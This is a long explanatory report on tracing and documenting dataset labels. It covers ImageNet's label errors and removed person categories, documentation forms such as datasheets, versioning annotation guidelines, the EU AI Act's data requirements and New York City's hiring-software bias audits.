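Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 validation pictures with seven trained annotators. They gave each annotator groups of related classes, so that they saw easily confused classes together, and showed them suggestions from AI models. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the pictures contained objects from more than one class, and 3.8% contained nothing from the 1,000 classes.

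The team had expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, but had to change them repeatedly. At first, annotators labelled every visible object. The results depended on how hard each person looked, since some objects, such as a sock in a picture of a fountain, covered only a few pixels. The team switched to labelling objects that stand out at first sight. Like the vets with the diabetic dogs, the annotators discovered parts of the definition only by applying it.

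Corrected labels therefore also depend on choices. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled*, compared this relabelling with one from 2020. Under the newer relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong after uncertain cases were excluded, while under the older one 15.7% were wrong. The two agreed on whether the original label was right for 86% of the pictures. An auditor can be confident that the error rate is well above zero, but the exact figure depends on whose definitions are used.

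The errors affect how models rank. In the validation set, every picture in the "canoe" class shows a kayak. Kisel and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to words, on this class. It classified 48% of the pictures correctly when the class was named "canoe" and 100% when they renamed it "kayak". Under the original name, the model's score fell because it correctly distinguished kayaks from canoes. Volkov and colleagues found that their corrections raised accuracy by 5–6 percentage points for general-purpose models that handle both text and images, but by at most 1.2 points for models trained on ImageNet's labels. The models trained on those labels had probably learned the dataset's labelling patterns, such as calling a kayak a canoe.

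Guo also found that, of the pictures all 66 tested models got wrong, 61% had a wrong label. An auditor with little time could check these pictures first, but couldn't use them to estimate the overall error rate because they aren't a random sample.

ImageNet remains in wide use despite these problems. Volkov and colleagues report that accuracy on the 1,000-class subset is still the most commonly reported measure in visual recognition, usually with the 2012 labels. The errors have also spread to newer tests. ImageNet-Hard, for instance, consists of pictures that a strong model could not classify. Guo found that 32% of those taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers, so a model's failure on them was weak evidence that they were hard.

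### How the person categories got in

Crawford and Paglen drew public attention to the categories for people in the full dataset. They found a child in sunglasses labelled as a "failure" and a "loser", and a young woman on a beach towel labelled "kleptomaniac". They also found many racist and misogynistic terms among the labels. They trained a classifier on the categories for people alone and put it online as *ImageNet Roulette*, where people could upload photographs of themselves. Hanna and colleagues report that it labelled a *Guardian* journalist with an ethnic slur.

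The experiment shows what a model can learn from these labels, but not that any commercial product had learned them. Crawford and Paglen acknowledge that people typically used ImageNet to recognize objects. The three person categories in the competition subset were scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

The offensive categories came from WordNet. In 2009 the creators removed every synset whose WordNet definition marked it as "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or a "slur". Many other offensive synsets had no such mark and stayed in. Wong, a professor who has studied biases in the dataset, told Wired (2019) that researchers had probably paid little attention because they were busy getting object recognition to work at all. The creators acknowledged to the magazine that their early quality control had been ineffective.

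Categories that can't be seen in a photograph entered the dataset by a different route. A search engine returns pictures for almost any word and favours the most distinctive ones. Yang and colleagues give the example of "Bahamian". The search returned people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions, and workers readily agreed on those pictures. Requiring agreement was supposed to keep out categories that were hard to judge, but for "Bahamian" it let through a stereotype, so the labels were reliable but not valid.

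### The 2019 filtering study

Yang and colleagues filtered the person categories in two stages. First, 12 graduate students from four countries marked any category that was offensive in itself or could offend if applied wrongly, such as a religion or sexual orientation. The researchers called these "unsafe" and the rest "safe". Crowdworkers then rated the safe categories from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy) for "imageability", which psychologists define as "the ease with which the word arouses imagery". The researchers filtered out categories with an average below 4.

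| Result | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |
| Total | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

Most of the unsafe categories were probably not slurs. In a post on the project's website, Yang and colleagues reported rating 2,394 categories that were either safe or merely sensitive. If the post and the paper describe the same judgements, 438 of the unsafe categories were offensive in themselves and 1,155 were sensitive, including "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist".

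Both criteria are proxies with limits that the researchers acknowledged. "Safe" applies only to the label, and they warned that it does not mean anyone can, or should, infer the label from a photograph. Imageability stands in for whether a category has visible signs, but the two do not always match. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, presumably because people can easily picture a daughter, but nothing in a photograph shows that a woman is one. Unfamiliar words also scored low. "Cotter", a Scottish Highland peasant, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36.

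The researchers also trained a model to recognize 143 safe categories and found only a weak correlation between its accuracy and imageability (0.23, where 1 is a perfect match). The category "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, scored just 2.5 for imageability, but the model identified 89% of its test pictures. High accuracy in this case was a sign of bad labels, because many of the pictures showed ancient artefacts with distinctive colours and shapes.

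The paper proposed deleting the unsafe categories and advised against training models on those that were hard to picture. The 2021 release deleted both groups. An outsider can confirm this by comparing the full dataset's size in 2011 and 2021. It shrank by 1,043,587 images, exactly the sum of the two groups (600,040 + 443,547). It also lost 2,674 categories, which matches the paper's figures, but ImageNet gives the number as 2,702 and does not explain the difference.

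The maintainers also found at least one face in 17% of the pictures in the competition subset, and released a version with the faces blurred to protect privacy. Models tested on it lost very little accuracy.

### What survived the repairs

Luccioni and Crawford examined the 2021 version and found that 25,593 images from deleted categories remained because they had also belonged to another category. Pictures from "songstress" stayed under "singer", which is harmless, but some from "cover girl" stayed under "G-string".

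The 158 remaining person categories also had problems. "Friend" and "stranger" describe relationships that a photograph cannot show. "Rapper" contained only Black men. "Model" consisted almost entirely of sexualized pictures of women, many of them pornographic. "Sleeper" included people photographed on trains and in parks without their knowledge.

The filtering method helps explain why such pictures remained. According to Yang and colleagues, the graduate students judged the categories, not the images as Luccioni and Crawford describe. "Model" is an inoffensive word, so the category passed regardless of what its pictures showed. Yang and colleagues do define safety for labels, although Luccioni and Crawford object that the study never defines it. But Luccioni and Crawford are right that nobody considered whether the pictures were safe for the people in them, who had never agreed to take part.

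The repaired version has also been slow to replace the old one. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 models in a popular online library, all trained on some form of the full dataset. Only one was trained on the 2021 version, although 20 of the models came out after its release. Another 24 were trained on the 2011 version, which the official website no longer offers, and 38 on copies made by Google or Microsoft. These figures come from a single library and do not cover commercial systems.

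The two sides disagree about whether better filtering could ever be enough. In a statement quoted by The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcomed the plan to delete images but doubted that it would resolve the deeper issues. Luccioni and Crawford argue that labelling people's identities from photographs without their consent is wrong in itself. Yang and colleagues would judge each use separately, and suggest that recognizing swimmers for safety monitoring might be justified.

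The critics' case is strongest for a label such as "stranger", which fails as a measurement regardless of the ethics because, in the terms used by Harvey and colleagues, the picture contains too little information. A "scuba diver" label can be accurate, because the equipment is visible. The objection to that label is about consent, and checking the labels against their definition cannot resolve it.

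Deleting data also makes later tracing harder. Crawford and Paglen warn that when a dataset disappears, researchers can no longer find out what existing systems learned from it. ImageNet's team reduced this problem by publishing the WordNet ID of each unsafe category, which lets anyone look up what the team removed without the slurs being reprinted.

### Marking the links

| Link | Status | Grounds |
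|---|---|---|
| WordNet supplied the categories and their definitions | Documented | The creators' papers, and WordNet itself |
| Search engines found pictures by keyword | Documented, but the list of engines is unknown | The creators' papers and talks |
| Workers could only confirm or reject a proposed label | Documented | The creators' description of the task |
| Workers' pay, backgrounds and reasons | Unknown | The creators did not disclose pay or backgrounds, and few texts by workers survive |
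| A shared name filled the black-footed ferret class with pets | Inferred | It fits the recorded steps, but so do rarity and inexperience |
| Unmarked slurs in WordNet passed the 2009 filter | Documented | The maintainers' own account |
| The 2021 release removed the categories that failed the 2019 study | Documented, apart from a small discrepancy | The image and category counts match the study |
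| Commercial products learned from the person categories | Unknown | Companies rarely disclose their training data |
| Public criticism led to the repairs | Inferred | The dates allow more than one reading |

The timing of public events can mislead an outsider about why a dataset changed. *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* notes that ImageNet's creators removed about half the images of people five days after the release of *ImageNet Roulette*, which makes the removal look like a response. But the maintainers say they began their project in September 2018 and disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019. Crawford and Paglen's essay confirms that the pictures became inaccessible that January. *ImageNet Roulette* therefore cannot have prompted the repairs, though it may have affected when the team announced them.

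Earlier criticism could still have played a part. Crawford and Paglen had been studying such datasets for two years, and in their essay they thank Olga Russakovsky, a member of ImageNet's team, among the people who had helped them or discussed the issues with them. The published record does not show what the three discussed, or when, so an auditor would have to ask them or find their emails.

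## What records let others follow the steps?

Several standard forms help developers record their decisions while they build a dataset, so that outsiders need not reconstruct them later. Even one recorded detail can expose a bad label. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) retells the case of a 2016 paper that presented a classifier for telling criminals from other people by their faces. The pictures labelled "criminal" were prison mugshots, and the others came from professional networking profiles. Because Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West knew these sources, they could argue that the classifier detected smiles, since people usually smile in profile pictures but not in mugshots.

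### What the main forms record

The best-known form of record is the datasheet. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed it in *Datasheets for Datasets* (first circulated in 2018, published in 2021) and modelled it on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. Developers answer questions about why they created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, how others may use it, and who maintains it. A datasheet is most useful for following the data from collection to release, but the newspaper's editors could complete one for their dataset of abusive comments without explaining why their guidelines leave out demeaning remarks.

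Bender and Friedman designed data statements for collections of text and speech in 2018. A data statement describes the language variety in the data, the speakers or writers, the situation in which they were communicating, and the annotators. Users of the Twitter collections in which annotators labelled so much African American English as offensive would have had a reason to check those labels if a data statement had shown that few of the annotators spoke the dialect. But a data statement describes annotators as a group, so it need not show how any two of them labelled the same tweet.

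CrowdWorkSheets, which Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues introduced in 2022, cover annotation in more detail. Developers explain how they worded the task, which annotators they wanted and why, which platform they used, and how they turned individual answers into final labels. The newspaper would have to disclose its rule for ties and say whether it looked for patterns in Ana and Tom's disagreements. But the form starts from a task already chosen, so it records less about why the editors decided to judge each comment separately.

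*Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (Fröhling, Sen and colleagues, 2023) introduces a record that also includes questions about the concept. It is designed for data from online platforms, which researchers usually find rather than create for their purpose. It combines questions from datasheets with a method from survey research, in which researchers go through a study step by step and list the errors that each step can introduce. These errors can affect what the data measure or whom they represent.

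The form starts with general questions about the dataset, such as who collected and funded it. Developers then explain which concept they wanted to measure and how they measured it, including any part they left out and any attempt to check validity. Later questions cover the platform, the selection of posts and users, the labels, and anything the developers removed. One question is about the platform's social norms, which matter to the newspaper because an insult in its comments might be ordinary banter on a football forum. The editors would have to report that their labels omit condescension and persistent pursuit, but not which definitions they had rejected or when they changed the guidelines.

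All these forms describe a dataset, usually from the point of view of whoever commissioned it. In *Documenting Data Production Processes* (2022), Miceli, Yang and colleagues proposed documenting the work of producing data instead. Over two and a half years, they conducted 33 interviews and five design workshops with data workers in Argentina and Bulgaria, among others. They wanted documentation to serve the workers as well as the client, and to record the circumstances in which people made the labels. In the face-labelling project in Sofia, such a record could have shown whether anyone questioned the client's list of seven ethnicities, and what the client replied.

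The table paraphrases some questions from each form. Those in the last row are examples of what a record of data production could cover.

| Form | Sample questions | What a reader might still not learn about the reply to Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Why did you create the dataset? Did you keep the raw data? Which uses should people avoid? | Why the guidelines omit demeaning remarks |
| Data statement | Who wrote the texts? What are the annotators' backgrounds? | That Ana and Tom disagreed about it |
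| CrowdWorkSheets | Which parts of the task are subjective? How do individual answers relate to the final labels? | Why the editors judge each comment separately |
| Total Error Sheets | Which concept should the dataset measure? Which parts of it does the dataset miss? | Which other definitions the editors considered |
| Record of data production | Who may change the instructions? What did annotators ask, and who answered? | Whether the label fits the editors' definition |

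### What developers report

Two studies by Geiger's team show what papers reported about labelling before these forms were well known. The first, *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020), examined 164 papers about classifying Twitter posts. The team looked for 13 pieces of information, such as who had labelled the posts and whether several people had labelled each one. Five annotators read every paper, at least two team members checked it again, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. Of the 164 papers, 74 used new labels made by people.

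For the second study, the team randomly sampled 200 papers published between 2013 and 2018 in the sciences, social sciences and humanities, and asked up to 15 questions about each. It found 141 papers with a new classifier, and 45 of those papers appeared to use at least some new human labels. In 39 of the 141, the team had to infer that people had made the labels.

| Information in the paper | Twitter study (74 papers) | Study of many disciplines (45 papers) |
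|---|---|---|
| Who the annotators were | 76% | 58% |
| How many annotators there were | 55% | 36% |
| Instructions with definitions or examples | 43% | 47% |
| Whether several people labelled the same items | 54% | 31% |
| How the annotators were trained | 15% | 16% |
| A link to the labelled data | 11% | 11% |

None of the 11 Twitter papers that used crowdworkers said what the workers were paid. In the second study, about two-thirds of the 45 papers left more than half of the questions about labelling unanswered. The samples are small, and Geiger and colleagues warn that a team can follow good practice without reporting it. Even so, a reader of a typical paper could not have repeated the labelling.

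*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent measurement, and it covers research on language. The researchers used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. They first tested the model on 41 papers that people had read and discussed. It matched the agreed answers 80% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other (79%).

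For 90% of tasks, papers reported how they recruited annotators, and for 86%, how many items those annotators labelled. The details an auditor needs to connect a label with a definition were missing most often. Papers reported training for only 19% of tasks and made the guidelines available for 34%. These figures are not directly comparable with Geiger's, partly because Geiger's team accepted a description of the instructions. They may also somewhat overstate how well papers document annotation in general, since Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched for papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract.

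Labels used to test models are less fully documented than labels in new datasets. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found this gap throughout the eight years. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examines papers in which people judged long texts written by computers. Only about half included the instructions given to the judges, and 23% omitted the number of judges. Most reported fewer than 8 of the 20 details on the study's list, and none reported all 20. When a developer claims that one model writes better than another, readers often can't tell what the judges meant by "better".

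Many users never read the paper behind a dataset and rely on its download page instead. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025), first published in 2023, checked these pages for 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four repositories. The pages described previous uses of the data in 95% of cases, but steps such as sampling, cleaning and labelling in only 39%. Two pages mentioned other ways the developers could have carried out these steps, and two advised against particular uses. No page explained what happened to older versions of the dataset.

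Similarly, *AdaQE-CG* (2026) reports that data cards, the summaries that accompany many datasets online, cover structure and collection fairly well but often neglect privacy, legal and ethical questions, and limitations.

### Why records are thin

Reuse is one reason labels are hard to trace. In Geiger's second study, 58 of the 103 papers with human labels took all of them from existing datasets. Researchers who reused labels could reasonably refer readers to the original documentation, but if it was poor, they could add little because they had not met the annotators or seen the trial runs. With each reuse, the people who could answer questions about the labelling become harder to find.

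Those who do make new labels gain little from describing them. *Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* (Zhao, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as diverse. The dataset was the main contribution in only 40 of the papers. The others also had to present a model, task or algorithm, which left less space for the data. Leading conferences have also tended to value new models over work on data. About three-quarters of the papers did not discuss the limitations of their collection method.

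Being open about problems can also hurt a paper's chances. Geiger and colleagues admit that they were tempted to leave out their own agreement scores, which might have lowered readers' confidence, but they published them. Before discussion, all their annotators agreed only 48% of the time on average. Readers know only from the team's explanation that most of the disagreements arose because someone had overlooked a detail in a long paper.

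Good records also take time. The Total Error Sheet has 42 numbered questions, many with several parts, and one person is unlikely to know all the answers. The newspaper's editors know why they chose the definition, but only Ana and Tom know which comments they found confusing. Reconstructing the answers later is expensive. Kunilovskaya's team spent about €6,300 of staff time extracting and agreeing on the details of 41 papers. The language model processed the other 1,603 for €8,300, but could not recover anything the papers had left out.

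Confidentiality can be a good reason to withhold information, but it can also be an excuse. Companies that outsource annotation may never learn how a contractor recruited or checked its workers, and Zhao and colleagues expect this problem to grow as more developers use contractors and keep their datasets closed. Annotators also have a claim to privacy. Kunilovskaya and colleagues want papers on subjective topics to report annotators' relevant characteristics but warn against collecting unnecessary sensitive details. The newspaper can publish Ana's and Tom's answers under codes instead of names and let an auditor see more under a confidentiality agreement.

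Standard forms help to some extent. In Rondina's study, 11 of the 25 datasets on Hugging Face had some information about the people who processed or labelled the data, compared with none of the 75 on the other sites. Hugging Face's template includes tags for this information. But a form can direct attention away from whatever it omits. Since 2009, medical researchers have used PRISMA, a 27-item checklist, for reviews of evidence. Geiger and colleagues cite one study in which fewer than 67% of papers reported the required information for nine of the items, and another in which authors left out relevant details that were not on the checklist.

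Reporting may also start to improve before a checklist is introduced. In 2022 the main conferences on language research began asking authors to complete a checklist that covers annotation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that reporting had been improving since 2018 and improved more slowly once the checklist was in use. They cannot tell what would have happened without it. Some developers now also have a legal duty, described in the next section, to keep such records.

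### A trace record for the abusive-comment classifier

None of the forms covers every decision in the newspaper's project, but a short record can. The one below describes 10,000 comments that Ana and Tom both labelled, and adds some invented details to the example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Concept | Abuse that drives readers away from the comments. The editors became concerned when regular readers stopped posting. Some of those readers left because nobody answered them, which this project does not address. |
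| Definition and source | "A comment is abusive if it insults, threatens or demeans a person or a group." The comments editor wrote this on 2 March without consulting readers or research. |
| Rejected definitions | "Repeated comments that drive someone away": rejected because the software scores one comment at a time. "Any comment that readers report": rejected because readers also report opinions they dislike. |
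| Proxy | An annotator's judgement that a single comment contains an insult, a threat or a slur from the list. |
| Guideline version | 1.0, dated 16 March. It omits "demeans" because annotators in the trial run could not agree on what the word covered. |
| Annotators | Two staff moderators on their usual pay, with one hour of practice. The public copy calls them A1 and A2. |
| Raw labels | Both answers for each of 10,000 comments, chosen at random from the past year. Both marked 1 on 300 comments and 0 on 9,200. They disagreed on 500. |
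| Aggregation rule | The final label is 1 only if both marked 1, because the editors would rather leave up a nasty comment than hide a fair one. |
| Known gaps | The labels miss demeaning remarks that contain no open insult, and persistent pursuit. They count jokes in which people apply slurs to themselves. The form did not record reasons. |
| Permitted uses | Hiding comments on this newspaper's site, with a right of appeal. Not for banning readers, estimating how much abuse the site receives, or moderating other sites. |

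An outsider who has the raw labels can test the editors' choices. Under the newspaper's rule, 300 comments count as abusive, or 3% of the total. If one annotator's mark were enough, the number would rise to 800, or 8%. Someone with only the final labels could not calculate the second figure or find the 500 disputed comments, which include the reply to Maria.

The rejected definitions also help editors when circumstances change. If the newspaper later buys software that can follow a conversation, its reason for judging comments one at a time will no longer apply. An editor who reads the record will know to reconsider the definition, but one who has only the guidelines may assume that nobody considered persistent pursuit.

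The entry on known gaps also has to be specific. If it names jokes that contain slurs, for example, an auditor can search the data for them. An entry such as "The labels may contain bias" would be true of almost any dataset and would give an auditor nothing to look for.

### Changing the guidelines midway

The record works only if Ana and Tom followed the same guidelines from start to finish, but annotators often discover problems once they begin. Suppose Ana stops after 4,000 comments to ask whether a sarcastic remark can be an insult. She has been marking such remarks 1, while Tom has been marking them 0. If the editors simply answer yes and tell both to carry on, the dataset will contain labels made under two different rules. The classifier may then be trained on two nearly identical sarcastic remarks, one labelled 0 and the other 1, and nobody will be able to tell whether the annotators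 disagreed or the rule had changed.

Li, Li and Cheng (2026), in *Canonical Procedural Actions*, developed categories for labelling what AI customer-service agents do in a conversation, such as asking for proof of identity or presenting a choice of products. They began without fixed categories and used four separate runs of a language model as annotators, which proposed 98 names for actions. The researchers merged, split or rejected these proposals, recorded their reasons, and produced a first list of 19 categories. Over four more rounds, each with 32 new conversations, they revised the definitions and gave every revision a version number.

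Before a final test, the researchers fixed their 24 categories, the instructions, the answer format, the comparison method and another 32 conversations. Two separate model runs labelled these conversations. The researchers would accept the definitions as version 1.0 only if review confirmed no new category, no two categories were repeatedly confused, and every label referred to real evidence in the conversation. They deliberately set no minimum agreement score. After accepting version 1.0, they applied it to 244 more conversations. The model proposed a new category three times and abstained five times. The researchers kept these eight cases for a future version and left version 1.0 unchanged.

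Freezing definitions keeps them consistent but doesn't make them correct. The two runs in the final test had an overlap score of 0.982, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers merged all 24 categories into one, the score rose to 0.986, even though a single category distinguishes nothing. They also had no human labels for comparison. Their project is a good model for keeping versions of definitions, but it provides no evidence that the definitions were right.

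Adapted to the newspaper, the procedure gives the editors two sound options. They can finish labelling all 10,000 comments under version 1.0 and save Ana's question for the next version. This is reasonable if sarcasm is rare, as long as they first tell both annotators how to apply the current wording and recheck the sarcastic comments already labelled. Otherwise, they can stop, write a new version, test it on comments not used in the revision, and relabel everything. The log below shows the second option.

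| Version | Date | Change and reason | Comments labelled | Reply to Maria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 March | First draft, including "demeans" | 100 in the first trial | Not included |
| 0.2 | 9 March | Removes "demeans" because annotators could not agree on it | 100 new ones in a second trial | Not included |
| 1.0 | 16 March | Same wording; the editors freeze it | Numbers 1 to 4,000 | Ana 1, Tom 0; final label 0 |
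| 1.1 draft | 2 April | Counts sarcastic insults, with examples, after Ana's question | 200 new ones in a third trial | Not included |
| 1.1 | 9 April | Same wording; the editors freeze it | All 10,000 | Ana 1, Tom 1; final label 1 |

The editors should keep the 4,000 old labels, marked with their version, but leave them out of the training data. An outsider can then compare them with the new labels to measure how much the new rule about sarcasm changed the labelling. Some labels will differ because annotators also change their minds when they see a comment again. To separate the two causes, the editors could ask Ana and Tom to label a small sample again under version 1.0 before showing them the new rule.

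The log should also record changes of annotator. Li and colleagues changed their language model's configuration during the final labelling and recorded which batches came from the earlier configuration. If Tom leaves and someone else takes over, the newspaper should likewise record which labels came from Tom.

Rogers and Crisan add that a record should show what depends on each item as well as where it came from. For the newspaper, this means listing the classifiers trained on each version of the labels. If the editors later find a mistake in version 1.1, they can look up which classifiers to retrain.

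## What does the law require to be recorded and audited?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of some systems to record how they labelled their data and what they assumed the data measured. Lawmakers have postponed that duty until at least December 2027. New York City already requires audits of some hiring software, but the auditors compare how often the software selects people from different groups and do not examine the labels.

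### What the AI Act requires

The Act's duties on data apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their purpose, such as hiring, credit scoring or emotion recognition. Others are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an independent safety check. The newspaper's comment classifier would almost certainly be in neither group. A model like CarCorp's, which estimated people's credit scores, would probably count as high-risk if a company used it in the EU.

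Article 10 sets out the rules on data. The European Commission's *Article 10* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists eight subjects that a provider (the company that markets the system under its own name) must manage. They include design choices, the origin of the data, annotation and labelling, likely biases, and gaps in the data. For personal data, the provider must also cover why the data were originally collected. In the health-cost case, this would have drawn attention to the label's origin in insurance claims.

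The provider must also formulate its assumptions, in particular about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". This comes close to requiring a written link between a proxy and its concept. CarCorp, for instance, would have had to state its assumption that a dealer would finance a person with a credit score above 500. But Article 10 does not expressly require the provider to test such an assumption.

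A later paragraph of the article may partly fill this gap by requiring data to be relevant and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors" in view of the system's purpose. A regulator could argue that labels which measure the wrong thing fail this standard, but the provider could reply that every bill or credit score in the data is accurate. Article 10 does not settle whether an error means a departure from the annotation guidelines or from the concept.

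Article 11 also requires the provider to prepare technical documentation that lets authorities judge whether the system complies. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents. Some of these belong in a trace too, but a provider could supply all of them and still omit decisions that an auditor would want to know about.

| Part of a trace | What the documentation must include | What the list does not expressly mention |
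|---|---|---|
| Concept | The system's intended purpose | A definition of the concept, and who wrote it |
| Target variable | What the system optimizes for, and the reasons and assumptions behind key design choices | The targets that the team rejected |
| Labels | The origin and selection of the data, and the labelling procedures | Each annotator's separate answers |
| Tests | The measures of accuracy, why they are appropriate, and signed and dated test reports | A comparison of the labels with the concept |
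| Changes | Relevant changes to the system during its life | Whether the team had seen a model's results before it changed the target |

Smaller companies may use a simplified form designed by the Commission, so how much they write about labelling will depend on that form.

### What applies in December 2026

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards meant to help companies comply and the national bodies that would supervise them were behind schedule.

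| Rule | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duty to tell people that emotion recognition is in use | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Articles 10 and 11, for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 10 and 11, for systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

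Some systems may never need this documentation. If a system was already on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in 2026 could therefore keep selling the same design to private employers without ever explaining its labels. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

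The July amendment also made it easier to check labels for bias. To find out whether a label is less accurate for one ethnic group, an auditor usually needs to know people's ethnicity, which EU law treats as especially sensitive. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases. A new Article 4a extends this permission to organizations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough.

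Providers must also delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends, if that comes first. This protects the people concerned, but outsiders may then be unable to repeat the check. A provider that wants others to trust its result should therefore keep the method and the group totals, as far as privacy allows.

### The limits on emotion recognition

The Act prohibits selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons (*Article 5*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

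Lawmakers explained the ban in a recital, an introductory note that helps people interpret a law. According to the European Commission's *Recital 44* page, they had serious concerns about the scientific basis of these systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person does not always express them in the same way. They also pointed to the power that employers and schools have over the people they observe. The scientific concerns apply equally to a shop that reads its customers' faces, although the ban does not cover that use.

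The ban can therefore apply to one use of a model and not to another. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*, a law firm's summary, gives the example of a call centre, which may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger, although the ban does not stop it from tracking its customers' emotions. The ban covers recruitment and admissions tests, but not systems that infer emotions from text alone or detect physical states such as pain or fatigue.

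Where emotion recognition remains legal, the organization using it must tell the people exposed to it. The European Commission's *Article 50* page includes an exception for systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crimes. The Commission explains in *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* that the notice need not state the system's purpose. A call centre could therefore tell customers that it analyses emotions without telling them which emotions, or how the training recordings were labelled. An organization that gives no notice risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

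Regulators have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written about a year after the ban took effect, no authority had yet announced any action under the Act's prohibitions.

### What New York's auditors calculate

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that plays a substantial part in decisions about hiring or promotion. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a rule that employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

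impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 women and 300 men apply for a job, and the software advances 60 of the women (30%) and 120 of the men (40%). The impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. If the software gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

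The data normally come from past use of the software. An auditor may combine records from several employers, and may use test data if there are too few real records. The city sets no pass mark, but US employment law has long used the "four-fifths rule", which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination.

An auditor can calculate all these figures without knowing what the software was trained to predict or how well anyone later did the job. Software that chose applicants by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1, while software that accurately picked the best applicants could have lower ratios if the groups that applied differed in experience. An auditor can therefore use the ratio to find a disparity, but not to tell whether the training label measured merit.

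Under the 1978 federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, employers were generally expected to show that a hiring test was valid if it selected one group much less often than another. They could do this, for example, by comparing applicants' scores with their later performance. New York's audit checks only how often each group is selected.

### The Stanford study of hiring software

A bias audit can miss many disparities when the auditor combines results from different jobs. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Stanford University study of 4 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,700 positions, all screened by software from a single vendor. Earlier research had averaged results across all the positions that a vendor screened for, while the Stanford team applied the four-fifths rule to each position separately.

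The team found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to at least one position where the software's selections broke the rule to their group's disadvantage. If the software had advanced these applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group, about 40,000 more applications would have gone forward.

Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained that a model might select too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so the averages look balanced. The invented figures below show how.

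| Job | Group A: applied, advanced | Group B: applied, advanced | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 1,000, 300 | 1,000, 500 | 0.6 (group A) |
| Finance | 1,000, 500 | 1,000, 300 | 0.6 (group B) |
| Both together | 2,000, 800 | 2,000, 800 | 1.0 |

Auditors can fix this problem by calculating a ratio for every position, which is also how US law evaluates such disparities. But this would still not examine the label. The Stanford team used the same kind of comparison as the audits, so its results show where the software favoured some groups, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have done the job better than those it advanced.

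### Do audits start too late?

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an auditor can certify an unfair policy if the audit begins after an institution has chosen what its system should predict. The auditor may confirm that the system predicts its target equally well for every group without considering whether the target was right. Ragnedda and Ruiu call the result "bias laundering". The institution turns a political choice into a technical target, which passes a test and is presented to the public with an auditor's approval, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

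Ragnedda and Ruiu propose a "power test" with four questions. The first, about who defined the problem, matters most for labels. The auditor would identify who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered, which proxies they used, and why those proxies represent the goal. The other questions concern who controls the data and the model, who benefits and who is harmed by errors, and who can contest a decision. Ragnedda and Ruiu would add these questions to existing impact assessments and contracts instead of creating a new agency.

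There is a good case for keeping audits narrow. An auditor can easily calculate New York's ratios from a table of applicants and outcomes, and a second auditor with the same table should get the same answer. The city can also quickly check whether an employer has published the results. The answer to "Who defined the problem?" is a written explanation, which is harder to compare between companies and easier to fill with reassuring language. A regulator would also need the authority to reject a poor explanation.

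Ragnedda and Ruiu also expect too much from disclosure. They believe their first question would have made it impossible to treat the difference between cost and need as a minor modelling choice. But the company could have named its proxy and defended it as standard practice. The strongest evidence against the proxy came from data on patients' health, not from disclosure.

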